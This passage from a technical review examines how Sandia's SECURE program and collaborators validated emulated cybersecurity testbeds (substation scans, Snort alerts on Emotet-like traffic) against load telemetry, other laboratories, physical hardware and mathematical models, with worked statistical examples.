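Thorpe and colleagues found no obvious universal indicator, and they acknowledge that the best measurement and limit may depend heavily on the scenario. They suggest that machine learning could combine several measurements into a better one. A more basic problem would remain, because they chose the limits after looking at the runs and then scored them on the same runs, which usually makes a limit look better than it is. To show that an indicator can find bad runs when nobody knows how crowded the server is, the team would have to set the limit first and then test it on new runs, preferably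 of a new scenario.

### Checks that need no baseline

The SECURE work extends an idea from Heller's (2013) Stanford doctoral thesis, *Reproducible network research with high-fidelity emulation*. Heller worked with Mininet, an emulator that uses lightweight isolation within one Linux system instead of full virtual machines. He pointed out that some parts of a wired network behave very predictably because they are hardware. He called properties such as a cable's constant delay and a switch queue's fixed capacity "network invariants". His version of the emulator, Mininet-HiFi, logs network events during a run and measures how far the emulated parts depart from these invariants.

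On a 100 Mbit/s link, for example, a 1,500-byte packet takes 0.12 milliseconds to transmit. If the log records two such packets leaving 0.05 milliseconds apart, the emulated link has sent them faster than the real one could. The correct value comes from the link's specification, so the experimenter can detect the fault from a single run, without assuming that a lightly loaded run is correct or tuning a limit for each attack scenario. Heller describes the invariants as universal, meaning they apply whatever the experiment, the host or the emulation software.

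Thorpe and colleagues chose telemetry because the outcome of their scenarios depends more on available resources than on network timing errors. In the earlier version of the paper, they also expected telemetry to generalize better to large experiments in which bandwidth is not the bottleneck. Their results give little support to this second reason, since the telemetry limits had to change between two fairly small scenarios. The first reason is fair, because Snort could fall behind for lack of processor time while every link keeps its proper delay, and a check on links alone would miss that. Neither approach shows directly whether a fault changed the result. For example, a link could break an invariant by a few microseconds without affecting an alert that takes 30 seconds.

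The two kinds of check could run side by side. In a 2017 post for the Open Networking Foundation, Mininet founder Bob Lantz called invariants a promising approach, but wrote that developers still did not fully understand how to validate an emulator's performance results without comparing them to real hardware. *Delay-based Fidelity Monitoring of Distributed Network Emulation* (2023) examined packet delay as a measure for emulators spread over several machines, where the copies compete for the connecting network as well as for processors.

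### Is the lightly loaded run correct?

The Thorpe study uses single-copy runs as its baseline, which assumes that one copy doesn't overload the host. If an experiment is large enough, or the server small enough, one copy could overload it, and every comparison would then be with a faulty baseline. Thorpe and colleagues call the assumption necessary for their study and concede that proving it could be hard. A partial check would be to run the single copy on a server with twice as many processors and see whether the result changes. This check would also miss faults that don't depend on load, like the delays that the e1000 network card added in SECURE's routing test.

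There is also some evidence that adding load to a host computer can sometimes improve performance. Crussell and colleagues began studying contention by running increasing numbers of isolated web client-server pairs, up to 80. Performance got worse sooner than they expected, but in some cases with two or four pairs, each client had better throughput than a client running alone.

They reported these results as preliminary and did not explain them. Power management is one possible cause, since modern processors slow down or sleep when lightly loaded and take time to wake up. If performance rises before it falls, a baseline of one copy errs slightly in one direction and an overloaded run errs in the other. The scanning study shows no sign of this, since its averages for two, four and five copies did not differ significantly from the average for one.

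Thorpe and colleagues also found that results differed markedly between physical hosts in their cluster that should have had similar specifications. Results from one machine are therefore a poor baseline for another, and an experiment that uses several machines should mix the settings across them. If all the fast scans ran on one server and all the slow ones on another, researchers could not separate the effect of scan speed from that of the server.

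### Discarding runs can bias the result

Thorpe and colleagues treat the loss of good runs mainly as waste. Losing these runs can also distort the results if the cause of the high load also affects the outcome on a real network.

For example, Pinar and colleagues explain that Snort may lack the capacity to inspect every packet when traffic is heavy, so some malicious packets pass without an alert. This would happen in a real utility too. Heavy traffic also raises the load on the host. Suppose that half of 100 runs have light traffic and a 95 percent chance of detection, and half have heavy traffic and a 60 percent chance. The correct average is 77.5 percent. If a load filter discards 40 of the heavy runs and none of the light ones, the average rises to about 89 percent because the filter has removed most of the runs in which the defender does badly.

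This bias could not arise in the Thorpe study because the team held every input constant, but it could if someone applied the same filter to a study with varying traffic. It would also affect tests of an AI system whose successful intrusions use more computing power than its failures.

The throughput filter is even riskier. Throughput is the amount of traffic divided by the time taken, so a slower scan has lower throughput almost by definition, and often a later alert. This does little harm in the fixed scan, where only the host computer can cause a delay. In the random version, the network drops 10 percent of packets, so a run can also be slow because several replies were lost. The filter would then remove some of the late alerts that the experiment is supposed to measure. The scoring method would not reveal this mistake, because Thorpe and colleagues score a filter by how closely the remaining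 results match the baseline, and a filter that selected runs directly by their alert time would score very well.

A safer approach is to use telemetry before the main experiment to choose a number of copies that the server can handle even at the most demanding settings. If a run still breaks a limit, the experimenter can repeat the same settings on an emptier server and keep the new result, whatever it is, so that heavy-traffic cases stay in the sample in their proper proportion. If the load stays high with only one copy on the server, the experiment needs a larger machine.

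## Repeating the experiment on other testbeds and on physical hardware

A faulty network card or a missing step in the setup can shift a result even on a host with plenty of spare capacity. Adding load will not expose such an error, but running the same experiment on a different system might. Sandia made such comparisons with another laboratory's emulator, physical servers and real power-grid equipment.

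### A second laboratory and a different emulator

Texas A&M University re-ran the substation scan on its own testbed, which uses the Common Open Research Emulator (CORE). CORE runs each device as a container, an isolated group of programs that shares an operating system with the other containers, whereas minimega gives each device its own virtual machine. Containers need less memory, but a glitch in the shared system can affect all of them. Sandia ran the scan on a server with 32 processor cores and 512 GB of memory, while Texas A&M fitted the whole network into one virtual machine with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory.

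Tarman and colleagues compared 100 runs of each version from each laboratory. Both teams used the same releases of Nmap and Snort, the same mix of 24 devices and the same two scanning speeds. In the fixed versions, both laboratories had found the same number of devices at every second. In the random versions, the averages were similar but not identical, and they agreed more closely for the fast scan than for the slow one. Tarman and colleagues attribute this to the fast scan's shorter duration, which gives the runs less time to diverge. For the slow random version, Huang and colleagues later reported that the largest gap between the averages was about 0.2 devices. The standard error of the difference is about 0.13 devices halfway through the scan, so chance could easily produce a gap that large in at least one of 175 seconds.

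The two teams reached this agreement only by working together. Sandia had already published a paper on the experiment and shared its configuration files for the network, Snort and the run schedule, but Texas A&M still lacked some details. The paper did not give an order for the fixed scan, because the original study had only used random orders. It reported that the network dropped packets but not which rules dropped them.

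Even after the teams had settled these points, their results differed substantially. They exchanged alert logs and packet recordings and found that only one laboratory restarted Snort between trials, which stops one scan from affecting the next. Once both did, the results matched much more closely.

An experimenter may not think of restarting a program between trials as part of the experiment, which is why a reader of the published paper could not have known about this step. The teams found it by looking for mistakes while their results disagreed. They had less reason to look once the results agreed, so the teams could have missed a mistake that happened to bring the two sets of results together. In a longer talk on the study, Tarman and colleagues concede that it can be hard to tell whether a small difference comes from the platform or from a detail that one team reproduced incorrectly.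 They recommend public repositories for configuration files.

A re-run like this also cannot reveal mistakes that both laboratories share. For instance, both assumed 10 percent packet loss. If that is wrong for a real utility, both sets of alert times are wrong in the same direction.

### Four measures of agreement

Each run produces a count of devices for every second, so comparing the testbeds at a given second means comparing two sets of 100 counts. The team tried four measures for this comparison. In the following invented example, the counts are the vulnerable devices found after 30 seconds, and the cumulative share is the fraction of runs that found that many or fewer.

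| Devices found | Runs on testbed A | Runs on testbed B | Cumulative share, A | Cumulative share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The t-test compares the averages, which are 1.1 and 1.3 devices. It divides the difference by its standard error:

t = 0.2 / (0.674 × √(1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.1

where 0.674 is the standard deviation of single runs, pooled from both testbeds. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal, is about 0.04. By the usual 0.05 standard, the testbeds differ significantly.

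The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative shares, which is 0.10. With 100 runs on each side, the gap has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant, so the difference is not significant by this test (p is about 0.7).

The area metric is the sum of the gaps, 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 devices. It has the same units as the measurement, which makes it easy to interpret, but it has no standard threshold for deciding that two sets of results disagree.

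The relative Hausdorff distance, which comes from the comparison of large graphs, allows one curve to move both sideways and up or down by some percentage to meet the other. Curve F is within ε of curve G if for every x there is a point x′ between (1 − ε)x and (1 + ε)x where

|F(x) − G(x′)| ≤ ε × F(x)

The distance is the smallest ε that works in both directions. In the example, the curves start at 0.20 and 0.10 for zero devices. Neither curve can move sideways there, because any percentage of zero is zero, so the lower curve would have to rise by 100 percent to reach the higher one. The distance is therefore 1.0, although the averages differ by only a fifth of a device.

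Tarman and colleagues saw similar jumps in the relative Hausdorff distance, which rose to at least 1.0 as soon as the curves separated, and they judged the measure unsuitable. They preferred the K-S test and the area metric together, the K-S test for its formal threshold and the area metric because it registers small gaps. They considered the t-test a poor choice because it compares only averages and its p-values varied much more than those of the K-S test.

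The t-test can miss a difference between testbeds when their averages are equal. Suppose every run on one testbed finds two devices, while on the other testbed, half the runs find none and half find four. Both average two devices, so the t-test detects no difference, but the K-S gap is 0.5 and the area is 2 devices. The complaint about unstable p-values is weaker, because with 100 runs the t-test works well on whole-number counts. In the table, it detects a shift that the K-S test misses. The standard K-S calculation assumes continuous data, so its p-values are too high for counts with only a few possible values, which makes two testbeds look more alike than the data justify.

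Alert times are continuous, so they should suit the K-S test better, but the results were the reverse of what a defender would want. The p-value was 0 for the fast fixed scan, where alert times on the two testbeds differed by milliseconds, and 0.155 for the slow random scan, where they varied by tens of seconds. The test compares the gap between the two sets of times with the spread within them. In the fixed scan, that spread was so small that a few milliseconds separated the sets almost completely.

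With 100 runs on each testbed, a p-value of 0.155 corresponds to a largest gap of about 16 percentage points, meaning that at some moment in the slow scan, Snort had raised an alert in about 16 more runs out of 100 on one testbed than on the other. Two identical testbeds would typically show a largest gap of about 12 points by chance. The data are therefore compatible with perfect agreement, but also with a difference large enough to matter. Tarman and colleagues conclude that experimenters should run statistical tests and also set thresholds for absolute differences.

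### Web servers on physical and virtual machines

The web-server tests came from a separate, earlier Sandia project that directly compared virtual machines with physical ones. Crussell and colleagues ran more than 10,000 experiments on three clusters and processed over half a petabyte of data. They measured each 90-second run at three levels: the application (pages delivered per second), the operating system (the calls a program makes to it, for example to read data) and the network (packets sent).

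In their published comparison, Crussell and colleagues call two averages close if they differ by no more than 10 percent, a figure they describe as arbitrary. Their application results for the two virtual network cards, e1000 and virtio, work out as follows:

| Link speed | Page size | Physical machines, pages per second | e1000, difference from physical | virtio, difference from physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
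| 1 Gbit/s | 500 bytes | 14,420 | −55% | −6% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1 MB | 112 | +1% | +1% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 MB | 6.97 | +1% | +2% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 500 bytes | 13,080 | −49% | +4% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 1 MB | 638 | −77% | −8% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 16 MB | 50.0 | −74% | −11% |

Five of the six averages are within 10 percent with virtio, but only two are with e1000. This matters because e1000 was minimega's default, and experimenters often left it unchanged.

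Measuring at several levels helped the team trace e1000's 13-second stalls and card resets to their cause. The application results showed only that the server was slow. The packet recordings showed that during a stall the server behaved as if the client had never acknowledged its data, although the client had. The operating system's log linked the resets to outgoing data that had stopped moving, a symptom of a known driver bug. The team planned to discard any future runs with this fault.

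The agreement with virtio is less impressive than it looks in the table, partly because the hardware differed. The physical tests ran on older servers with 24 logical processor cores, while the virtual machines ran on newer ones with 64 cores and faster network cards. The better hardware may have offset some of the overhead of virtualization.

Some of the apparent agreement also came from the monitoring, because recording packets and system calls, which caused a 5 to 13 percent slowdown, affected the physical machines more. On the physical testbed, the packet recorder ran on the same machine as the web software. On the virtual testbed, it ran on the host, outside the virtual machine. When the team switched off all monitoring, physical machines delivered 60.1 of the 16 MB pages per second on the fast link and virtio delivered 42, a gap of 30 percent, compared with 11 percent with monitoring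 on. For the smallest page on the slower link, switching off monitoring increased the gap from 6 percent to 13 percent.

At the lower levels, the testbeds differed more. All of them sent the same number of bytes per page, as expected. But the physical client averaged 547 read calls to receive a 1 MB page on the slower link, while the virtio client averaged 325. A 16 MB page took 834 packets on physical machines, 1,087 with virtio and 1,527 with e1000. Network cards and their drivers bundle data into larger pieces before passing it on, and each does so differently. These differences matter when an experiment tests an intrusion detection system's capacity to inspect packets, but not when it only counts delivered pages.

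Despite its poor speed and its stalls, the e1000 virtual card came closer than virtio to matching the physical machines' jitter, the variation in how long packets take to arrive. Jitter was between 0.26 and 0.29 milliseconds on the physical machines, depending on page size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 milliseconds with e1000 and 0.10 to 0.16 with virtio. An attack that depends on small timing differences might therefore behave more realistically with e1000.

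Crussell and colleagues also compared the order of system calls. From each physical run they built a table of the probabilities that one call follows another, then calculated how likely that table was to generate the sequence recorded on a virtual machine. The virtio sequences were less likely than the physical ones by a factor of 10 to the power of 33,288. Because the sequences were two million calls long, this amounts to a probability about 4 percent lower per call. Multiplying probabilities over a whole recording turns slight differences into enormous ones, which makes the measure hard to use for deciding whether a testbed is good enough.

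An older Sandia study, *Verifying the Usefulness of Experimental Data from Virtual Test Beds* (Webb, Wu and colleagues, 2015), found less favourable results. It compared response times on physical and virtual machines under varying load, and found statistically significant differences both in the response times and in the percentage by which they changed with load. These findings do not contradict the web-server results, since a difference can be statistically significant and still be well under 10 percent.

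### The scan on physical computers

SECURE itself made two comparisons with physical equipment. In the first, the team ran the scan on identical computers in Carnac, a Sandia cluster, and configured each for a different role. The computers ran the same operating systems and applications as the emulation. Pinar and colleagues report that the scan results and Snort's detection times both matched the emulation very well, partly because the software was identical.

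This comparison is a good test for emulation artifacts because it removes the virtual machines and changes little else. A fault like the one in e1000 should show up as a difference between the two sets of results. The comparison cannot test whether an ordinary computer is a fair substitute for a substation device, since both sides used ordinary computers. Pinar and colleagues don't report the number of runs or a measure of agreement, so a reader cannot tell how large a difference in detection times would have gone unnoticed.

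### Real field devices at Texas A&M

For the second comparison, the team used RESLab, a power-systems laboratory at Texas A&M with real industrial equipment. It was a hybrid of hardware and emulation, and the paper by Huang and colleagues specifies which parts were which:

| Part of the experiment | In RESLab |
|---|---|
| 4 vulnerable devices, which accept the connection | Physical: one automation controller and three protective relays |
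| 8 safe devices, which send a refusal | Emulated in CORE |
| 12 devices that don't respond | Emulated in CORE, with a physical switch blocking the probes |
| Scanner and intrusion detection system | Two physical laptops |
| Link between control center and substations | Physical network switch |

A protective relay disconnects equipment when it detects an electrical fault. Like other field devices, it has much less computing power than a server, and the team wanted to know whether that would slow its replies enough to change the results. They had too few physical devices for all 24, so they used them for the vulnerable targets.

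This choice is better suited to studying what the attacker finds than to studying detection, because Snort's alert depends on the refusals, and emulated devices sent all of them.

Each fast run had a three-minute slot and each slow run a five-minute slot, so 1,000 runs of each of the four versions would take about 11 days. The laptops could not signal each other through the switch, so they followed a timetable. The team had to synchronize the laptops' clocks before each series, because otherwise a recording could have contained traffic from the wrong trial. At first the switch copied each packet to the Snort laptop twice, once when it entered and once when it left, which doubled the number of alerts until the team changed the settings.

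The scanner also could not reach the field devices, because the relays and the controller accepted connections only from the control center's automation controller. The team solved this by adding the scanning laptop to each device's list of permitted addresses. Huang and colleagues point out that a real attacker would have to impersonate the automation controller.

A scan from the engineer's workstation finds four vulnerable devices in the emulation, but it would have found none on the real equipment as first configured. The team removed this difference before collecting any data, so it does not appear in the statistics. That was reasonable for a test of whether real devices answer a probe as quickly as emulated ones, but the permitted-address list matters more than reply times for estimating how often such an attack would succeed.

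The emulation and RESLab also dropped packets in different places. The emulation dropped them at all machines, while RESLab dropped them only as they arrived at the scanning laptop, because the team could not configure losses on the relays or the controller. If the emulation lost 10 percent of probes and also 10 percent of replies, an attempt would fail 19 percent of the time instead of 10. After two attempts, at least one vulnerable device would be missing in about 14 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent in RESLab. A thousand runs on each testbed would reveal this gap, but the final counts in the fast scan agreed almost perfectly, so the effective loss rates were probably similar.

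Huang and colleagues compared 1,000 runs from each testbed, using a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test for each second of the scan. The fixed versions gave identical results on the testbeds. In the random versions, every p-value was above 0.05. The lower p-values for the safe devices in the slow scan came between 80 and 130 seconds, where the averages also differed slightly. The team considers the emulation validated on the basis of these results.

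By the end of the fast scan, the scanner has found nearly everything it can find, so almost any two working testbeds would agree. Huang and colleagues make this point when they discuss why the curves converge, yet their paper describes the perfect match at the end as a strong statistical result. The middle of the scan is a harder test of whether the testbeds agree.

Huang and colleagues also redrew 1,000 runs at random from each set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the p-values 500 times. In the fast scan, the lowest 5 percent of these p-values were below 0.05 for much of the time and sometimes close to zero. They still read the whole collection as strong support for equality, but it is better evidence that the p-value is unstable. Redrawing adds noise to both sets, and the result does not show how far apart the testbeds are. The same 500 redraws could have provided a confidence interval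 for the difference in the average number of devices found, which would have shown this.

Pinar and colleagues reported in September 2021 that the two teams had run out of time to compare detection times in RESLab. The 2023 paper describes a script that calculates the time from the start of the scan to the first alert, but the paper analyzes only device discovery. Its public data set lists the number of devices found at each second but no alert times. Only the Carnac runs therefore support the claim that SECURE's emulation reproduces detection times on physical machines.

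*Virtualization of Industrial Control System Testbeds for Cybersecurity* (Alves, Das and Morris, 2016) compared a virtual industrial control testbed with a physical one and studied the effects of cyberattacks on both. Huang and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no other study that validated an emulated control network against physical field devices, a claim that is true only in a narrow sense.

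### Setting a margin in advance

Ordinary significance tests start by assuming that two testbeds are equal. As in the overload study, they can therefore miss a large difference when there are few runs and flag a trivial one when there are thousands.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that a difference large enough to matter exists unless the data rule it out. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the true difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the data have ruled out a difference that large. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the method tests each end separately at the 5 percent level.

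Suppose that alert times in a slow random scan have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, that the averages on two testbeds differ by 2 seconds, and that the defender has decided beforehand that a difference of less than 5 seconds is harmless:

| Runs on each testbed | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test of equality | Equivalence within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.7 to 6.7 seconds | No significant difference (p = 0.48) | Not shown |
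| 1,000 | 0.5 to 3.5 seconds | Significant difference (p = 0.03) | Shown |

The ordinary test passes the comparison with too little data and fails the one with enough, while the equivalence test does the opposite. The equivalence test would also resolve the odd result for the fast fixed scan, where the K-S test gave a p-value of 0 for a difference of milliseconds. That difference is well within any sensible margin, such as half a second.

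Showing equivalence can take many runs. If Snort detects about 70 percent of scans by a certain time and the margin is 5 percentage points, two identical testbeds would need about 1,800 runs each to have a 90 percent chance of passing the equivalence test. With a margin of 10 points, they would need about 450 each.

Crussell and colleagues used a margin of 10 percent but applied it to the averages without allowing for sampling error. For the 1 MB page on the fast link, virtio was 8 percent slower, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 3 to 12 percent, so the true difference could exceed the margin. Four of the six virtio results with monitoring switched on pass the stricter test, which allows for sampling error.

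The same exercise strengthens the RESLab result. With 1,000 runs on each side, a K-S p-value above 0.05 means that the observed gap between the cumulative shares was at most about 6 percentage points. The number of vulnerable devices found ranges from zero to four, so the observed averages differed by at most 4 × 0.06, or 0.24 devices. Allowing for sampling error raises this to about 0.3. The data therefore support the claim that, at any second of the random scans, the emulation reproduces the average number of vulnerable devices found to within about a third of a device. Whether that is close enough depends on the use. The margin would also be more convincing if it had been chosen before seeing the results.

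Sandia already had a procedure for this when SECURE began. In *Evaluating Emulation-based Models of Distributed Computing Systems*, Jones, Gabert and Tarman (2017) recommend a test that starts by assuming that the averages differ by at least a threshold. The threshold should follow from the model's purpose, and the experimenter should justify it in writing. They also want whoever approves the model to share responsibility if it proves wrong. Tarman later led the emulation work in SECURE, but the program's comparisons used tests of equality.

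Jones and colleagues tried their method on a server that translates internet names into addresses, which attackers can flood with requests. They built an emulated and a physical version with the same number of processor cores and the same memory, and raised the load from 10,000 to 100,000 requests per second in steps of 10,000. At each step they sent 30 ordinary requests and timed the replies. Their first study required the two versions' response times to be statistically indistinguishable, and the emulation failed. They found that the emulated network could not sustain the requested load. The emulation passed a second study, which tested only whether it could predict the effect of logging on the server. Jones and colleagues stress that an experimenter can validate a model only for a particular use.

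### Laboratory hardware and working networks

The web servers, the Carnac computers and the RESLab equipment were all in laboratories, running experiments the researchers had designed. None of these comparisons used a deployed operational network.

Jones and colleagues explain that researchers can rarely experiment on the system they care about, so they commonly build a simplified physical version, simplify the emulation to match, and compare the two. They then have to argue that whatever they left out makes no difference. Jones and colleagues' own study began with a real attack on an organization's network, but they tested the emulation against one physical server under artificial load. They argued that the server's performance depended only on the requests reaching it.

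That argument is harder to make for the substation scan. The laboratory networks had no staff at work and no misconfigured machines producing refused connections of their own, and either could change when Snort raises an alert. All the field devices in RESLab came from one manufacturer, and Huang and colleagues list other manufacturers and communication protocols as future work. Jones and colleagues advise against assuming that a validation carries over even to a different cluster or set of emulation tools until there is more evidence about their effects.

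Data from a working utility would help validate a model, but would not validate it permanently. Jones and colleagues adopt four conditions that must hold for validation to be possible: the behaviour must be measurable, stay the same over time and not depend on conditions outside the model, and there must be plenty of data. They warn that models involving detailed human behaviour are especially likely to fail the second and third conditions, because people adapt. The time a relay takes to answer a probe can meet all four, but the behaviour of an intruder who changes tactics after the first refused connection probably cannot.

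## Mathematical models checked against emulated networks

The SECURE team wrote mathematical models for two steps of its attack scenario, the malware's command-and-control traffic and the scan of the substations. It checked both models against emulation, having already checked the emulation of the scan against physical hardware. *Science & Engineering of Cyber Security by Uncertainty Quantification and Rigorous Experimentation*, the project's handbook (Pinar, Tarman and colleagues, 2021), calls the emulation of the malware traffic a "ground truth" model.

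### The malware-traffic experiment

The experiment represents a utility's office network in which some computers are infected with Emotet, a banking Trojan that first appeared in 2014 and has since infected more than a million machines. Snort inspects each packet separately and raises an alert when its contents match a known pattern, or signature. In the scanning experiment, Snort instead counted refused connections over a minute.

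The emulation needs only four virtual machines. One produces the whole office's ordinary traffic, and another produces traffic that imitates the packet structure and timing of Emotet's 2018–2019 variant. A third is the server for this traffic, and the fourth runs Snort. The quantity of interest is the total number of alerts, true and false, up to each second of the run.

In the version Thorpe and colleagues used for their overload study, the network carries 1,000 ordinary packets a second, of which 1 in 1,000 happens to contain the signature. It also carries 20 malicious packets a second, of which 3 in 20 contain it. Pinar and colleagues cite published observations that an infected machine sends 4 to 10 packets a second, so the malicious traffic represents two to five infected machines.

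### From packets to alerts

Pinar and colleagues compare Snort to a water filter that catches most of the lead, sometimes removes harmless fluoride, and lets water bypass it when the flow is too strong. Their model combines random packet arrivals, a chance that each packet triggers an alert, and a limit on how much traffic Snort can inspect.

The packets arrive as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate. A packet raises an alert if it contains the signature and Snort recognises it. The team found that Snort recognised the signature about 95 percent of the time, both in recordings of real Emotet traffic and in the emulated imitation. If every packet in a Poisson stream has the same independent chance of raising an alert, the alerts also form a Poisson process, and the rates from the two streams add up:

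alerts per second = (1,000 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.15) × 0.95 = (1 + 3) × 0.95 = 3.8

After t seconds, the expected total is μ = 3.8t, and the probability of exactly k alerts is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

After ten seconds, the average is 38 alerts with a standard deviation of √38, or about 6.2. The chance of no alert in the first second is e^(−3.8), or 2.2 percent. One calculation gives the whole distribution, which the emulation can only approximate with many runs. But the result depends on settings that are easy to misreport. Pinar's closing slides list the share of malicious packets with the signature as 1 in 8 for an earlier round of the same study, which would give 3.3 alerts a second.

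A quarter of the 3.8 alerts a second are false. On a network without any malware, the same ordinary traffic would produce 0.95 alerts a second, or about 82,000 a day, and staff would soon stop reading them. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is the top of a range that the team set by expert judgment because it found no published values. At the bottom of the range, 1 in 100,000, the traffic would produce about 820 false alerts a day.

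The study uses alerts as a stand-in for detection by administrators, whom it does not model. When the team later linked the attack steps, it counted ten alerts within 16 seconds as a detection. At 0.95 false alerts a second, a network without malware would reach that threshold in about 94 percent of 16-second periods, so the team evidently used settings that produced far fewer alerts.

### When Snort cannot keep up

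If an overloaded Snort skips packets regardless of their contents, then

share inspected = capacity / traffic

whenever the traffic exceeds the capacity. The packets in the experiments averaged about 200 bytes, so 1,020 packets a second amount to 204,000 bytes. At the lowest capacity the team considered, 100,000 bytes a second, Snort would inspect 49 percent of the packets and raise about 1.9 alerts a second instead of 3.8. At 500,000 bytes a second it would inspect everything.

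In this minimal version, an overloaded Snort raises alerts more slowly but never stops. In the team's example of an overloaded Snort, however, the number of alerts levels off. Pinar and colleagues explain that when traffic far exceeds capacity, Snort may stop raising alerts until it clears its memory buffer. Their full model therefore includes a finite memory as well as a speed limit.

### The scan as a tree of possibilities

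Each state of the scanning model consists of three lists: devices still to be scanned, devices the scanner is probing, and devices it has finished with. Devices of the same type are interchangeable, so the model only needs to track how many of each type are on each list.

The fast scan begins by choosing 6 of the 24 devices. In random order, the probability that the batch contains f silent devices, c that refuse the connection and v vulnerable ones is

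C(12, f) × C(8, c) × C(4, v) / C(24, 6)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The likeliest batch has three silent devices, two that refuse and one vulnerable device, with a probability of 220 × 28 × 4 / 134,596, or 18 percent. There are 25 possible combinations, and each starts a branch of the tree.

Each branch then splits according to which replies arrive. If an attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time, the probability that all three responsive devices in the most likely batch answer the first probe is 0.9³, or 73 percent. The probability of this path so far is 0.18 × 0.73, or about 13 percent. The model repeats the probes that timed out, moves the finished devices to the last list and chooses the next batch from the remaining 18. It continues until it has scanned every device.

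The model calculates the probability that the attacker knows of two vulnerable devices after 30 seconds by adding the probabilities of all the branches where that is true. It finds the alert times by applying Snort's rule of five refusals within 60 seconds to the same branches. This method has no sampling error, but the tree grows quickly with the number of devices. Pinar and colleagues claim a speed advantage over emulation only for small networks.

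### The scan in ns-3

The team also rebuilt the scan in the network simulator ns-3. The simulation's two main components are the network and an imitation of Nmap. Pinar and colleagues do not mention a simulated Snort, so the simulation can estimate what the attacker finds but apparently not when an alert occurs.

The team lists two ways its simulation differs from the emulation. First, the simulation gives every field device its own subnet, a separately addressed section of the network, whereas the emulation puts all the devices on one. The team inherited this layout from the example code it started with. It expected little effect on timing, but the layout limits the simulation to 255 devices.

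The other difference is in how ns-3 represents devices that the attacker cannot use. The emulation uses firewall rules to make these devices refuse connections or stay silent. In ns-3, a device that refuses connections has no program to accept them, and unused addresses stand in for the silent devices. This may not matter for counting vulnerable devices. But a router on a real network may report that an unused address is unreachable, while a firewall can discard the probe without replying. The simulation would therefore be a poor way to study whether an attacker can tell a protected device from an empty address.

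Pinar and colleagues expect the simulation to correlate well with the emulation "if implemented correctly," but they report no statistical comparison of the two for this scan.

### How closely the models matched

For malware traffic, the mathematical model's average number of alerts generally fell inside the emulation's 95 percent confidence interval, both when Snort could keep up and when it could not. Vugrin, Hanson and colleagues (2024) later published the work as *Experimental Validation of a Command and Control Traffic Detection Model*, reporting that the estimates were "mostly" inside the intervals and that the model was 70 to 3,000 times faster than the experiments. Some estimates outside the intervals are not a concern in themselves, since even a perfect model would fall outside a 95 percent interval about one time in 20.

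The agreement is stronger evidence when it is based on more runs. In the worked example, ten runs would give an interval of about plus or minus 4.4 alerts around an average of 38, and a model that was wrong by 10 percent would pass more often than not. With 1,000 runs, the interval would be plus or minus 0.4 alerts, and the same model would almost certainly fail.

The check of the scanning model was demanding by this standard. The model's average number of vulnerable devices stayed inside the interval from 1,000 emulated runs, even though that interval extended only about 0.06 devices on either side of the average halfway through the scan. Pinar and colleagues also report that the model's alert times closely tracked the emulation's.

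For the malware traffic, the team compared whole distributions as well as averages, using the K-S test at each second. In their example, the p-value dips around the ninth second but never falls below 0.1. Pinar and colleagues don't say how many runs they used for it. With 100 runs, a p-value above 0.1 would still allow a gap of up to 12 percentage points between the cumulative distributions, and with 1,000 runs, up to 4 points. The p-values at successive seconds also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because each second's total includes the alerts from earlier seconds. In the Poisson model, the totals after nine and ten seconds have a correlation of 0.95.

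These tests can easily miss a wrong assumption. Suppose the traffic generators send exactly 1,000 and 20 packets every second, instead of a random number, and choose at random which packets contain the signature. The average would still be 3.8 alerts a second, but the spread between runs would be about 5 percent smaller than in the Poisson model. Detecting this difference with the K-S test would take roughly 10,000 runs. This error is harmless for most purposes, but other wrong assumptions about traffic are not.

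### Errors that the model and the emulation share

Comparing a mathematical model with an emulation can reveal a mistake about how real software behaves, as it did with the scanner's undocumented behaviour, but not an assumption that both share.

Pinar and colleagues calibrated the malware-traffic model on an initial set of emulation runs and then tested it on additional runs. Using separate runs was good practice, but both sets came from the same kind of testbed with artificial traffic. The model's agreement with the additional runs therefore shows that it reproduces the emulator's results well, but not that it can predict how many alerts Snort would raise in a working office.

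Office traffic tends to come in bursts, such as when backups start or everyone logs in at nine. Suppose that Snort can inspect 1,000 packets a second, and that traffic alternates between busy minutes with 1,800 packets a second and quiet minutes with 200. The average is 1,000, so a model with a constant rate would predict that Snort misses almost nothing. But in the busy minutes it would miss 44 percent of the packets. If the malware sends messages at a steady rate, 22 percent of them would pass unchecked. An emulation with steady background traffic would make the same error as the model.

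SECURE's physical comparisons reduce the risk of this kind of error in the scanning model, but they did not include the malware traffic. The malware model is partly based on real data, since the 95 percent recognition rate and the volume of malicious traffic come partly from recordings of real Emotet traffic, but those recordings provide little information about how Snort handles a busy office network. Pinar and colleagues conclude that the model is "a reasonable proxy for the actual system," but their comparisons only support using it as a proxy for the emulation. That is enough for one of the team's purposes, which was to reduce sampling error by combining model runs, which take little computation, with a few emulation runs.

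### Estimating the discrepancy

The usual remedy for model-form error is to add an explicit discrepancy term to the model:

real result at x = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x is the known conditions, such as the traffic rate, and θ is the quantities the experimenter tunes, such as the recognition rate. The discrepancy δ(x) is the systematic gap that remains between the model and reality at the best value of θ. The experimenter estimates δ(x) from real measurements under several conditions, usually as a smooth curve with its own margin of error. The margin widens away from the measured conditions, so predictions there are less certain.

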